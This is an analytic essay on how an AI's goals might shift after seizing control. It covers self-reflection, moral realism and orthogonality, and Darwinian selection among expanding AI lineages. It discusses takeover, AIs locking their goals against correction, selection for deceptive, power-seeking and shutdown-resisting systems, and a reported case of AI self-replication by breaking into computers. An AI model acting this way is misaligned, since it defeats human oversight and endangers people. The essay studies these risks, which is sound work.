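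How an AI divides resources among its drives can depend as much on the returns to each drive as on the drive's strength. Suppose the AI gives novelty a weight of 9 and people a weight of 1. If each drive has logarithmic returns, so that every doubling of its resources is worth the same, the AI does best by giving people a tenth of its resources. If each drive has constant returns, a unit of resources is always worth nine times as much when spent on novelty, so the AI does best by giving people nothing.

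The AI's opinion of its drives can matter even more. Suppose two AIs begin with identical drives and differ only in which drive they would rather have. The first is slightly prouder of its concern for people than of its love of novelty, and each round of reflection raises the ratio of concern for people to love of novelty by 10 per cent. After 50 rounds, concern for people has about 93 per cent of the total weight. The second prefers its love of novelty, and each round lowers the same ratio by 10 per cent, which leaves concern for people with about 0.06 per cent.

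The order in which the AI hears arguments could also decide whether reflection brings it closer to human values. One argument is that people are the most surprising things in the known universe. Another is that the AI could invent minds more surprising than any person. If the AI hears the first argument first, it may firmly commit to protecting people and then treat inventing new minds as only an extra project. If it hears the second argument first, it already finds people dull when it hears that they are surprising.

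### What happens when models revise their own values

Language-model agents may have practical reasons to begin reflecting on their goals. On a long task, an agent has to keep track of why it is doing each step. For example, it might look for fake product reviews so that it can judge the product, which it is doing because a user asked. It could then ask why it does what users ask. There may be no clear answer, because its goals are only implicit in its parameters. But an agent that misunderstands its own goal is likely to fail at it, so it has some reason to investigate.

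An AI reflecting on its values might reach a conclusion that nobody intended. It could decide that harmlessness requires keeping people safe by force, or that helpfulness only means following instructions and that it can write those instructions itself. It might test such ideas by imagining cases far outside its training, such as what it would do if it ran the world, and after a takeover that case would be real. If it then settled on an answer, it would want to prevent its later thinking from changing that answer, so a short period of reflection could have permanent effects.

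A kind child usually becomes a kind adult, partly because the brain mechanisms behind empathy keep working while the child learns to reason. A language model may have nothing similar to keep its values steady as it thinks.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with itself, and adopted it or stopped. In some of the 54 runs he told the model to make itself better, in others to make itself happier, and in the rest he gave it no goal.

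Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. No model adopted deception, manipulation or power-seeking as a value, even with no assigned goal. The shared values were already in the first prompts the models wrote, so further reflection did not produce this apparent convergence. Stroganov also asked five of the models directly about their values, without any prompt rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, as we would expect if the models were mostly expressing values they had acquired in training.

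In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of four main values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version of its prompt had included. When asked to make itself happier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

The instruction to seek happiness also made the models mention the user, the person they were supposed to serve, less often. Only 31 per cent of their prompts mentioned the user when they were trying to be happier, compared with 99 per cent when they were trying to improve. They mentioned humans in general about as often in both cases.

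A model's statements about its values may have little effect on its behavior. In one run, GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times without stopping on its own, and it described its changes as great advances. Stroganov compared the model's answers before and after 20 of its revisions, and a judge could not reliably prefer either version in any of the 20 cases.

Other experiments show that the arguments a model reads can change both its stated views and its behaviour. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions with each other for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 25 per cent. When the researchers tested what the models would do in similar situations, each had changed its choice about 40 per cent of the time. Stated positions shifted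 early in a conversation, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer.

The researchers also gave models long political texts to read. Afterwards, Grok 4 changed its position on 27 per cent of political questions and GPT-5 on 14 per cent. When the models searched the web for their own material instead, the figures fell to 11 and 2 per cent. A ruling AI would also choose its own reading, so it could reflect for a very long time without encountering an argument for human interests that it had not chosen to hear.

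## Whether moral truth could draw an AI's goals

An AI that judges its goals by its own standards may never come closer to human goals. Moral realism holds that there is also a standard no mind invented, because some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares such truths to mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove the same theorem all get the same result. If moral truths are like that, all three might also come to agree about cruelty.

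Moral truth might influence any AI's goals, whatever they were at first. Human text can influence only AIs that learn from people, and a basin of attraction around human values can draw in only AIs that already care what people want. But an AI designed to grow crystals and built without human data might still discover that suffering is bad, just as it could discover that there are infinitely many primes.

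For this to help people, four claims have to be true:

- There are moral truths.
- A powerful AI would find them.
- Finding them would move the AI to act on them.
- Acting on them would be good for humans.

If there are no moral truths, the AI has nothing to find. If they exist, an AI that never found them, or found them and didn't care, would keep growing crystals. An AI that found and obeyed them might still get rid of us, if morality required it.

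Suppose we give the four claims probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. Their product is 0.072, or about 7 per cent. Even if we gave every claim 0.8, the result would be only 41 per cent. With the first set of probabilities, there is also a 5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4) that moral truth moves the AI but does not make things good for people.

These numbers are invented. Each one must also be conditional on the earlier claims being true, because the claims are not independent. For example, if moral truths were ordinary facts about what makes creatures suffer, an AI could easily find them but might not care about them.

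### Whether there are moral truths an AI could find

Some goals look like mistakes even when nothing is wrong with the facts or logic behind them. Bostrom discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows what agony is like and plans consistently, but he still seems to be making an error. If he is, a goal can be wrong in itself, and wanting only crystals might be wrong in the same way.

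An anti-realist can agree that the man is foolish without believing in moral truths. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, for example, thinks that putting "it is true that" before a moral claim adds nothing to it, yet he is as certain as any realist that people shouldn't stamp on babies. Confidence in our moral views is therefore weak evidence that they describe something an alien mind would also find.

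Moral progress, such as the turn against slavery, may be weaker evidence than it seems that moral truth draws people's goals. In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that anyone with modern values will think history has moved in the right direction, because it has moved toward those values. They also suggest other explanations for the change, such as the economic success of liberal societies. An AI that needed no human workers would have no such economic reason to be liberal.

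If there are moral truths, such as that torture is wrong, it would be strange for a superintelligence to miss them. It would know a great deal about numbers and logical necessity, which can't be observed directly either.

The gap might exist because a false moral theory can be perfectly consistent, whereas a false theorem eventually contradicts something else. An engineer who relies on a false theorem may also build a bridge that falls down, but an AI whose goal is to grow crystals would grow just as many if it believed a false moral theory. Careful reasoning, like reflection, might therefore lead minds with different starting points to different moralities. A moral realist can accept this and still think that humans were lucky enough to start in a good place.

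Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when we should say that an AI has an ethics of its own. The AI must derive its own principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict, not just give good answers to moral questions. Lu compares Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of moves and scoring positions by rules that people had designed. AlphaGo found new strategies in the board game Go that professional players began to study. An AI with its own ethics would be more like AlphaGo, and people might learn morality from it.

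But games won showed which of AlphaGo's strategies were better. Ethics has no comparable test that everyone accepts, so an AI could invent a new morality without having discovered a true one. The crystal-grower might not even look for moral truth, since it could study moral philosophy just to predict or deceive people.

### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom, who named the thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The man who ignores future Tuesdays could be extremely intelligent in this sense.

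Moral realism alone does not refute the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom allows that there might be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. But an AI could be a superb planner and still lack the ability to fully understand them. It might also have another desire strong enough to override the moral one. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs and desires, in which case theories about how human beliefs produce motives would not apply to it.

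Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*. He accepts that the thesis is literally false, because an AI that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and an AI could not function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material. Setting such cases aside, he argues that people who reject the thesis have to defend very strong claims. They must say that no efficient AI could exist for some particular goal, and that a human society would fail to build an AI with that goal even with vast resources and a million years to try.

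Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligent AIs would converge on one morality or a few. He thinks this sounds plausible if we call them rational beings but ridiculous if we call them very efficient algorithms. He quotes a commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Designers who expected this convergence and didn't want it would also try hard to prevent it. After a takeover, the crystal-grower would be the designer, and it would want its successors to care about crystals, not ethics. If it failed to ensure that, Armstrong would ask why its successors should all end up with the same goal when errors could just as easily give them many different ones.

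A realist can answer that errors scatter only when nothing pulls them together, and the dispute is about whether moral truth does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a related criticism. Armstrong argues that few combinations of intelligence and goal are impossible, but readers can easily take this to mean that intelligence is equally likely to go with any goal. He also argues against only the extreme claim that every superintelligence humans design would converge. A thousand coin tosses could all come up heads, but nobody should expect it. A brilliant crystal-grower with no interest in morality might likewise be possible but unlikely.

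A more modest version of the thesis avoids this problem. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good. This is enough to justify worrying about a takeover, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how an AI's goals would change afterwards.

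In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström uses a suggestion from Armstrong to picture an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis holds, the path could end almost anywhere. If moral truth draws in every sufficiently intelligent AI, all paths end at one point, unless morality leaves some choices open. There could also be a moderate number of end points, in which case the AI's starting goal would determine which one it reached. The path might also never settle.

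### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) think that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, an AI would need general intelligence, the kind humans have, to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

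Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved program for playing Go. It is supposed to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To realise this, it must be able to think about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not then also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Humans have such thoughts and sometimes change their goals because of them.

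Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but it will not conclude that it is. Suppose the Go program takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins at Go". If killing everyone would not change its number of wins, the program will correctly conclude that killing everyone is not bad. If "bad" instead means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "reduces pleasure minus suffering", the program will conclude that killing everyone is bad, but it will still do it if that helps it win.

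He admits that this reply would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and have to obey, a combination he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it is true but gives it some probability. He also concedes that part of his case is circular, because it assumes that an AI could have the kind of stable final goal that such truths would overturn.

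He is less convincing when he suggests that humans change their goals because we are confused about what we want, while the Go program has a precise goal. An AI that came out of ordinary training, with its goals mixed in with its skills, would probably be confused too. Müller and Cannon may well be right that such an AI would question its goals, but unless moral truth provided a way to answer, it would have to use the standards it already had.

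### Whether moral knowledge would move an AI to act

Philosophers disagree about whether you can believe that something is wrong and not care at all. Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. Externalism is the view that someone can sincerely judge that stealing is wrong and feel no reluctance to steal. In a 2020 survey of 1,429 respondents, reported in PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, 41 per cent accepted or leaned toward internalism and 39 per cent externalism.

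If internalism is true, it may seem that an AI that learned the moral truth would have to be at least somewhat good. A realist could add that anyone who really understands how bad agony is can see a reason to prevent it. If the AI could feel pleasure and pain, it might learn how bad agony is from its own experience, notice that nothing makes its pain more important than anyone else's, and start to care about ours.

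The best reply is in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, which considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well but are unmoved by it. An example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and has no wish to behave ethically. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say he doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, perhaps because he uses the word only to report what other people call wrong. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not made a real moral judgment, which Dung says is "not comforting".

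Internalism, the view that a belief counts as moral only if it motivates, does not by itself make moral truth more likely to draw an AI's goals. If internalism is correct, an AI that truly believed killing was wrong would be reluctant to kill, but it is much less certain that a highly intelligent AI would ever have that belief. Someone who for this reason raises from 0.3 to 1 the probability that moral knowledge would motivate an AI should also lower the probability that the AI would acquire such knowledge, perhaps from 0.8 to 0.24. The probability that the AI would both acquire moral knowledge and be motivated by it would then still be 0.24.

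Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh this motivation. An AI that wants to grow crystals might not be normal in the required sense. Even if it were, it could be slightly reluctant to kill but want crystals much more.

Dung also thinks that realists, who believe there is a moral truth to find, are less likely than others to be internalists, who believe that finding it must motivate whoever finds it. Dung reports that about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accept or lean toward realism, and about 41 per cent accept or lean toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The actual overlap could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent, and Dung's view would put it below 27.

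Intelligence and goodness may be connected in a way that doesn't depend on the meaning of "moral judgment". Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to the morally important features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths tend to have certain cognitive deficits. If he is right, morality could be hard to remove from a general intelligence without damaging the rest of its mind.

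Dung answers that this would make an AI good at moral reasoning without making it want to be moral. Reinforcement learning can train a system to pursue almost any reward skilfully, including a meaningless one. Some game-playing AIs have learned to go round in circles forever because it earns points. But Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could make a system good at a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. If only certain rewards can produce that much ability, they may also limit which goals the system can have.

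An AI could also avoid learning moral truths. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if internalism is true, people may prefer not to learn moral facts that would make them act against their own interests, much as some people dislike lectures about giving to charity. If the crystal-grower suspected that studying ethics would make it care less about crystals, it would have an even stronger reason to avoid doing so.

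Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. Decent people would refuse it, even for a large reward. She argues that an AI whose concern for humans was truly part of its identity could refuse to delete that concern for the same reason. But the argument applies equally to an AI whose goal was to grow crystals. It would refuse a pill that made it love babies, because it would then grow fewer crystals.

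She makes only modest claims for moral realism. She thinks it would give humans and AIs "a decent chance" of sharing moral values, but points out that recognizing a duty does not force anyone to act on it. She also expects such agreement to fail while humans control AIs by force, because an AI would not willingly keep values that people had used to suppress it. A takeover would remove that obstacle.

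### Whether the moral truth would be good for humans

Most moral theories that humans take seriously imply that killing people to make room for crystals is wrong. Many also imply that the takeover was wrong. An AI that came to accept one of these theories might stop harming the survivors, apologise, and give them back some control over their future. This is the best reason to expect a moral AI to be good for us, but it holds only if moral truth resembles the theories we already have.

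Even a familiar moral theory could lead an AI to wipe out humanity. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right act is whichever produces the most pleasure minus suffering. Häggström recounts Bostrom's discussion of hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram per second. Human brains are far less efficient. If the resources that support one happy person could support a thousand equally happy digital minds, a utilitarian AI would have reason to replace eight billion people with eight trillion of these minds. The crystal-growing AI would have been safer for the few million people it left alone on land it didn't need.

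Bostrom suggests a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe becomes hedonium and humans keep the Milky Way. This would give up very little hedonium, since the Milky Way is only one galaxy in about a hundred billion. But people can make this compromise only if they can still choose an AI's values. An AI that had to do whatever was best would not leave us the Milky Way, because a galaxy full of hedonium would contain far more pleasure than a galaxy full of people.

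An AI that followed other moral theories would treat us differently. If it followed Immanuel Kant, it might refuse to kill or deceive any rational being, but do little to help us live well. It might instead follow rules that everyone would accept if they didn't know what position in society they would have. These rules could protect us very well if the AI counted us as members of society, but it might leave us out, just as people usually leave out animals when they imagine choosing such rules.

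The moral truth may also be unlike any theory we have. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as very weird or even alien, since nothing guarantees that it matches what we already want. They think the gap would be much smaller if morality depended on our preferences, but then different minds would have less reason to agree. So moral truth is more likely to draw in an AI that wants to grow crystals if moral realism is true, but it is also less likely to suit us.

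Müller and Cannon, who are sceptical of the standard argument for AI risk, see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best. They add that a superintelligence might reach this conclusion, and that acting on it might not harm anyone. Sekatskaya expects an objective morality to cover how we should treat AIs. An AI that discovered such a morality would have a duty to disobey people who treated it as a mere tool.

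Some realists say that if it is right for an AI to replace us, we should not want to stop it. If that replacement is right, and long reflection would lead humans to the same moral truth as the AI and make them care about it, the AI's future would contain most of what we would value on reflection. Its goals would then be in the near-human region but outside the survivable one.

### What a takeover would tell us about the pull

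If moral truth strongly moved powerful AIs, we might expect it to move them before they seized the world, so a takeover would be evidence that it does not. The earlier numbers give a 12 per cent chance that moral truth exists, that a powerful AI would find it and that it would move the AI (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3). Suppose an AI able to seize power would do so 10 per cent of the time if moral truth moves such AIs, and 50 per cent of the time if it does not. After a takeover, the 12 per cent falls to 0.012/(0.012 + 0.44), or about 3 per cent. If there is still a 60 per cent chance that the truth would be good for humans, the chance that it would lead the AI to rescue the survivors is less than 2 per cent.

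The evidence would be weaker if the AI knew little about ethics when it took over. Dung notes that an AI could probably overpower humanity without being superintelligent if it was better than us in a few strategically important areas. The crystal-grower might have been brilliant at hacking and chemistry but mediocre at philosophy. Moral truth could then begin to influence the goals of its more capable successors, provided that one of them took ethics seriously before the AIs learned to fix their goals in place. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to fix its goals as soon as it could.

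## What selection would favour in an expanding AI population

Unlike reflection or moral truth, selection can change which goals are common among AIs without changing any AI's mind. After a takeover, the AIs in charge might spread across the solar system and then the galaxy, copying themselves as they go. If those that cared about people copied themselves slightly more slowly, care for people would become rare.

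The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for natural selection:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: new individuals tend to resemble the ones they came from.
- Unequal spread: some kinds of individual leave more successors than others.

These conditions don't require genes, so they can hold for ideas, products or software. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs will meet all three. Inheritance is the easiest to meet because it doesn't require an AI to copy itself. New AIs can imitate older ones, or their makers can reuse a design and training data that worked before.

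After a takeover, the other two conditions, variation and unequal spread, would depend on who had taken over. A single AI that ran a billion exact copies of itself would have inheritance without variation. A group of AIs from several companies would vary from the start, and they would spread unequally if some could get more chips and power stations than others. Selection would favour some goals over others only if the goals themselves caused the difference in spread. An AI whose goal is to make cubic crystals would build mines and rockets at the same speed as one whose goal is to make hexagonal crystals, so selection would not favour either.

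### Unequal copying and imperfect copying

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄

Here z measures a trait of each AI. Let z be 1 if the AI keeps some resources for humans and 0 if it doesn't, so the average, z̄, is the share of AIs that do. An AI has w successors in the next generation, and w̄ is the average of w. The difference between an AI's trait and the average trait of its successors is δ. E means the average over all AIs in the present generation.

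The first term covers unequal copying. The covariance Cov(w, z) equals E(wz) − w̄z̄, and it is negative if AIs that keep resources for humans tend to have fewer successors. The second term covers change in transmission, when successors differ from the AIs that made them. If we count an AI that has changed its mind as its own successor, this term includes random errors, the pull of human text and deliberate reflection.

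Suppose two AI lineages start with equal numbers. Each AI in the indifferent lineage has 2 successors on average. Each AI in the caring lineage has 1.98, or 1 per cent fewer, because it sets something aside for humans. The population average is 1.99, and the covariance between caring and number of successors is 0.5 × 1.98 − 1.99 × 0.5 = −0.005. Dividing by 1.99 gives −0.0025, so if copying is perfect, the caring lineage's share falls from 50 per cent to 49.75 per cent in one generation. After n generations its share is 0.99ⁿ/(1 + 0.99ⁿ), which is about 27 per cent when n is 100 and 0.7 per cent when n is 500.

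Now suppose copying is imperfect, so that 1 per cent of the caring AIs' successors turn out indifferent and 2 per cent of the indifferent AIs' successors turn out caring, perhaps because they learned from human text. The second term is then about +0.005, twice the size of the first and opposite in sign. The caring share rises in the first generation and eventually settles at about 59 per cent. If both error rates are a hundred times smaller, selection outweighs the copying errors and the caring share settles at about 2 per cent.

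A 1 per cent disadvantage in growth can be decisive or nearly irrelevant, depending on how faithfully AIs pass on their goals. Biologists can often ignore changes introduced during transmission, because animals don't put what they learn into their genes. AIs could pass on what they learn, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that they could also improve themselves by design instead of relying on chance mutations. Soon after a takeover, while AIs still copy their goals poorly, transmission might matter more than selection. Once they copied their goals almost perfectly, even a small difference in growth could decide which goals became common.

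### How long the race would last

An expanding population may run out of room before a small disadvantage has time to build up. An AI that starts with one star and keeps doubling its holdings will fill a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars after about 37 doublings. A lineage that started with half the holdings and fell 1 per cent further behind its rival with each doubling would then still have 41 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion such galaxies, and filling them would take only about 34 more doublings.

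| Growth lost per doubling | Share after 37 doublings (one galaxy) | Share after 71 (20 billion galaxies) | Share after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.06% | almost none |
| 1% | 41% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 48% | 38% |

The limit on space therefore protects goals that take few resources to pursue, but does almost nothing to protect those that take many. Hendrycks stresses that AIs could go through generations quickly, changing their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But changing its code doesn't give an AI more territory, so if AIs compete for territory, the number of doublings matters more than the number of software versions.

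Competition could continue once the galaxy was full, however. AIs could seize territory from one another, or one program could displace another on the same machines. Each contest would allow further selection, so the shares in the last column might matter after all. Lineages could also compete by outlasting one another. If two lineages start with equal territory, one loses 1 per cent of its territory to accidents every thousand years and the other loses 2 per cent, and neither replaces its losses, the less durable lineage's share of the remaining territory falls from half to about 27 per cent in 100,000 years.

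*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses a computer model to show that Darwinian evolution can happen among things that never reproduce. In the model, units that changed their surroundings strongly enough could beat competitors that were better at persisting. AIs in a full galaxy might similarly prevail by changing the conditions everyone else has to live in. That would endanger humans, who need a narrow range of temperatures and a particular mixture of gases.

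### The argument that selection favours selfish AIs

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions are selfish in this sense without knowing anything about genes. They often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions gentle to every cub would soon disappear.

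His argument starts with competition between companies before any takeover. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will tend to make less money, and companies will copy the less restricted one. An AI that a business can easily switch off is more likely to be switched off than one built into its daily operations. Companies that let AIs make more of their decisions will outcompete companies that check everything. After many rounds of this competition, the most common AIs will be those that seek power, deceive people when it benefits them, and protect themselves.

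He then considers why kindness evolves in nature, and finds that none of the usual reasons would give AIs much reason to be kind to humans. One is reciprocity, in which an animal that helps another may later get help in return. Vampire bats, for example, give blood to hungry neighbours. Humans could repay AIs only while we had something they wanted. Ravens are clever, but people rarely cooperate with them because they can do so little for us.

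Trade doesn't remove the difficulty. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the weaker party can do the work where its disadvantage is smallest. But this assumes that both parties keep what they own. If an acre feeds a farmer who produces 1 unit of goods, and the same acre could hold machines that produce 1,000, an AI gains more by taking the acre than by buying from the farmer.

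Kinship is another source of kindness. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if rb > c, where r is their relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the loss to the helper. For two exact copies of an AI, r is 1, so selection favours any sacrifice that helps the copy more than it hurts the helper. Between an AI and a person, r is close to zero. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that this has not led us to treat cows well.

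Groups whose members help one another can also outcompete groups of cheats. But a group of AIs that supported humans would lose to a group of AIs that didn't, unless the humans contributed more than they used. Loyalty within a group also often goes with cruelty to outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which are affectionate within their own troop and vicious towards others.

All this gives us good reason to doubt that selection would make AIs kind to people, but it is weaker evidence that selection would make them kill us. After a takeover, AIs gain nothing by deceiving humans, and the selection pressure against sparing us depends on how many resources that would take. Christiano and Greenblatt estimate about a billionth of the available resources or less. A lineage that lost a billionth of its growth at every doubling would need about a billion doublings to fall from half the population to 27 per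 cent.

Even that overstates the long-run disadvantage, since a lineage has only one Earth to preserve however many stars it holds. The larger danger is delay at the start. Suppose keeping the Earth liveable delays one lineage by a month while its rival expands. The delayed lineage ends up with about 49 per cent of the total if each doubling takes a year, but only about 5 per cent if each takes a week. Selection against sparing people could therefore be brief and severe during the first rush for the solar system's resources, and very weak afterwards.

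### Breeding instead of blind selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs will probably meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks infers too much from this. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, resemble their parents, and differ in how many puppies they leave. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because for thousands of years people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Other breeds are vicious because people bred them to fight. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the result of domestication depends on what the breeder wants, whereas blind selection tends to produce selfishness.

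People can also steer commercial competition toward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. But Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral", reproducing without supervision and fighting one another for resources over many generations, we should expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off.

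Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, draw a similar line in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the standards and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They are less confident that breeding is safe. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they write that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do it.

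In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that farmers and dog breeders also selected for what they could see, without knowing the underlying genetics. He considers present AIs fully domesticated and thinks they have no drives of their own like those of evolved animals. Today's systems cannot settle the disagreement, because few AIs have had the chance to compete for many generations outside human control.

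After a takeover, humans would no longer be the breeders. Boudry and Friederich expect very capable AIs to plan their own evolution, since they would have little reason to leave it to chance. If they are right, the crystal-grower would breed its successors for skill at growing crystals and loyalty to that goal, much as people bred sheepdogs. Those successors might be unselfish, even readily sacrificing themselves to grow a larger crystal, but this would not make people any safer.

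Their account also suggests that selection on goals might be weak even among rivals. Animals inherit mainly from their parents, but AIs could borrow improvements from anyone. If the indifferent lineage in the earlier example designed a better engine, the caring lineage could copy the engine without the indifference. Borrowing would remove differences in growth that came from skill and leave only those that came from goals.

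### Goals that can wait

An AI's goals may make no difference to how fast it expands. Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants only to spread as far and as fast as possible. The first AI can still send out the fastest probes it can make, claim everything within reach, and wait until the expansion is over to build cities.

The only unavoidable handicap is that each probe must carry instructions for what to do at the end. A probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and factory designs, so the extra instructions might add a billionth to its stored data and slow it by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or about four light days. A collision with a speck of dust could matter more. Because the universe is expanding, probes can only ever reach galaxies within a few billion light years, so the race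 ends before the handicap has much effect. It would eventually be fatal if space with usable resources went on forever.

The crystal-grower could use the same strategy, and so could an AI that wanted paperclips or one that wanted to torture people. If they were equally patient, they would expand at about the same speed, so selection would not favour any of their final goals, and the goals that were common at the start would remain common.

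This depends on the probes' instructions surviving the trip. A probe that lost them would travel just as fast, so selection wouldn't remove it, but error-correcting codes could make such losses very rare. Each lineage must also be able to hold what it has claimed. If it had to use all its resources for defence forever, it would never build cities or crystals.

An AI can wait a billion years to build a paradise, but people already alive need the Earth to stay habitable now, when the race to expand is most urgent. A patient AI that cared about us might therefore take the Earth apart for materials and keep scans of our brains, planning to restore us later. This could be a good outcome if the AI valued us as individuals and a restored copy counts as the same person, but people who don't believe a copy would be them would call it extinction.

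### Whether long views win

Selection would still favour patience. In *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a competition to control the distant future, though almost every competitor has planned only for the near future. Predators plan a few moments ahead in a chase. Farmers learned, after long cultural selection, to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can make modest plans over a few years. He expects competition to keep favouring those who plan further ahead, until those who plan for the distant future dominate.

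The table above shows how strong this effect could be. If an impatient AI gives up 10 per cent of its growth for its own pleasure now, it will hold 2 per cent of the galaxy when a patient rival that began with equal resources holds 98 per cent. Some altruists are patient because they care as much about a being who will live in a billion years as about one alive now. Selection could therefore remove some kinds of selfishness and leave altruists in a strong position.

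Selection may favour patient AIs, but an AI can be patient in pursuit of any goal. One whose only goal is to grow crystals may be just as patient as an altruist. It has no reason to prefer a crystal today to two tomorrow, and it will reinvest everything for as long as that means more crystals in the end.

Hanson thinks it would be wonderful if the distant future were no longer neglected. He admits he is wary of powerful entities whose preferences disagree with those of living humans, but fears that ruling them out would mean neglecting the future forever. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he adds that the further ahead you plan, the more you have to worry about rivals. A firm whose costs are slightly too high can probably survive the next year, but may not survive for decades. An AI with a long view would notice small drains on its resources that an impatient one ignored, and humans might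 be one of them.

### Whether selection narrows which goals persist

A 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues that selection would work against simple goals such as making paperclips and, if it pushes goals toward anything, would push them toward intelligence itself. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it argues that when AIs improve themselves and compete in complicated environments, the winners will tend to have goals that lead them to become more intelligent, keep their options open and understand the world better.

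One reason the essay gives is that a paperclip is a human concept. An AI that values paperclips must keep working out what counts as one as its understanding of physics changes, and it must refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. An AI that directly valued greater ability would not have to do either. The essay also argues from the human case, in which evolution gave us a desire for status and a taste for exploring the next valley, and with greater intelligence these grew into category theory and expeditions to Antarctica.

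The usual answer is that a paperclip-maker can value intelligence as a means, doing science and gathering computers now and making the paperclips later. The essay grants this but doubts that the arrangement would survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world. That doubt is reasonable for messy minds like those of present AIs. But remembering what a paperclip is probably slows growth about as much as carrying extra instructions on a probe, perhaps by a trillionth rather than by 1 per cent. Showing that selection would remove the goal before space ran out would require showing that the goal slows growth a lot, and the essay doesn't estimate how much it does.

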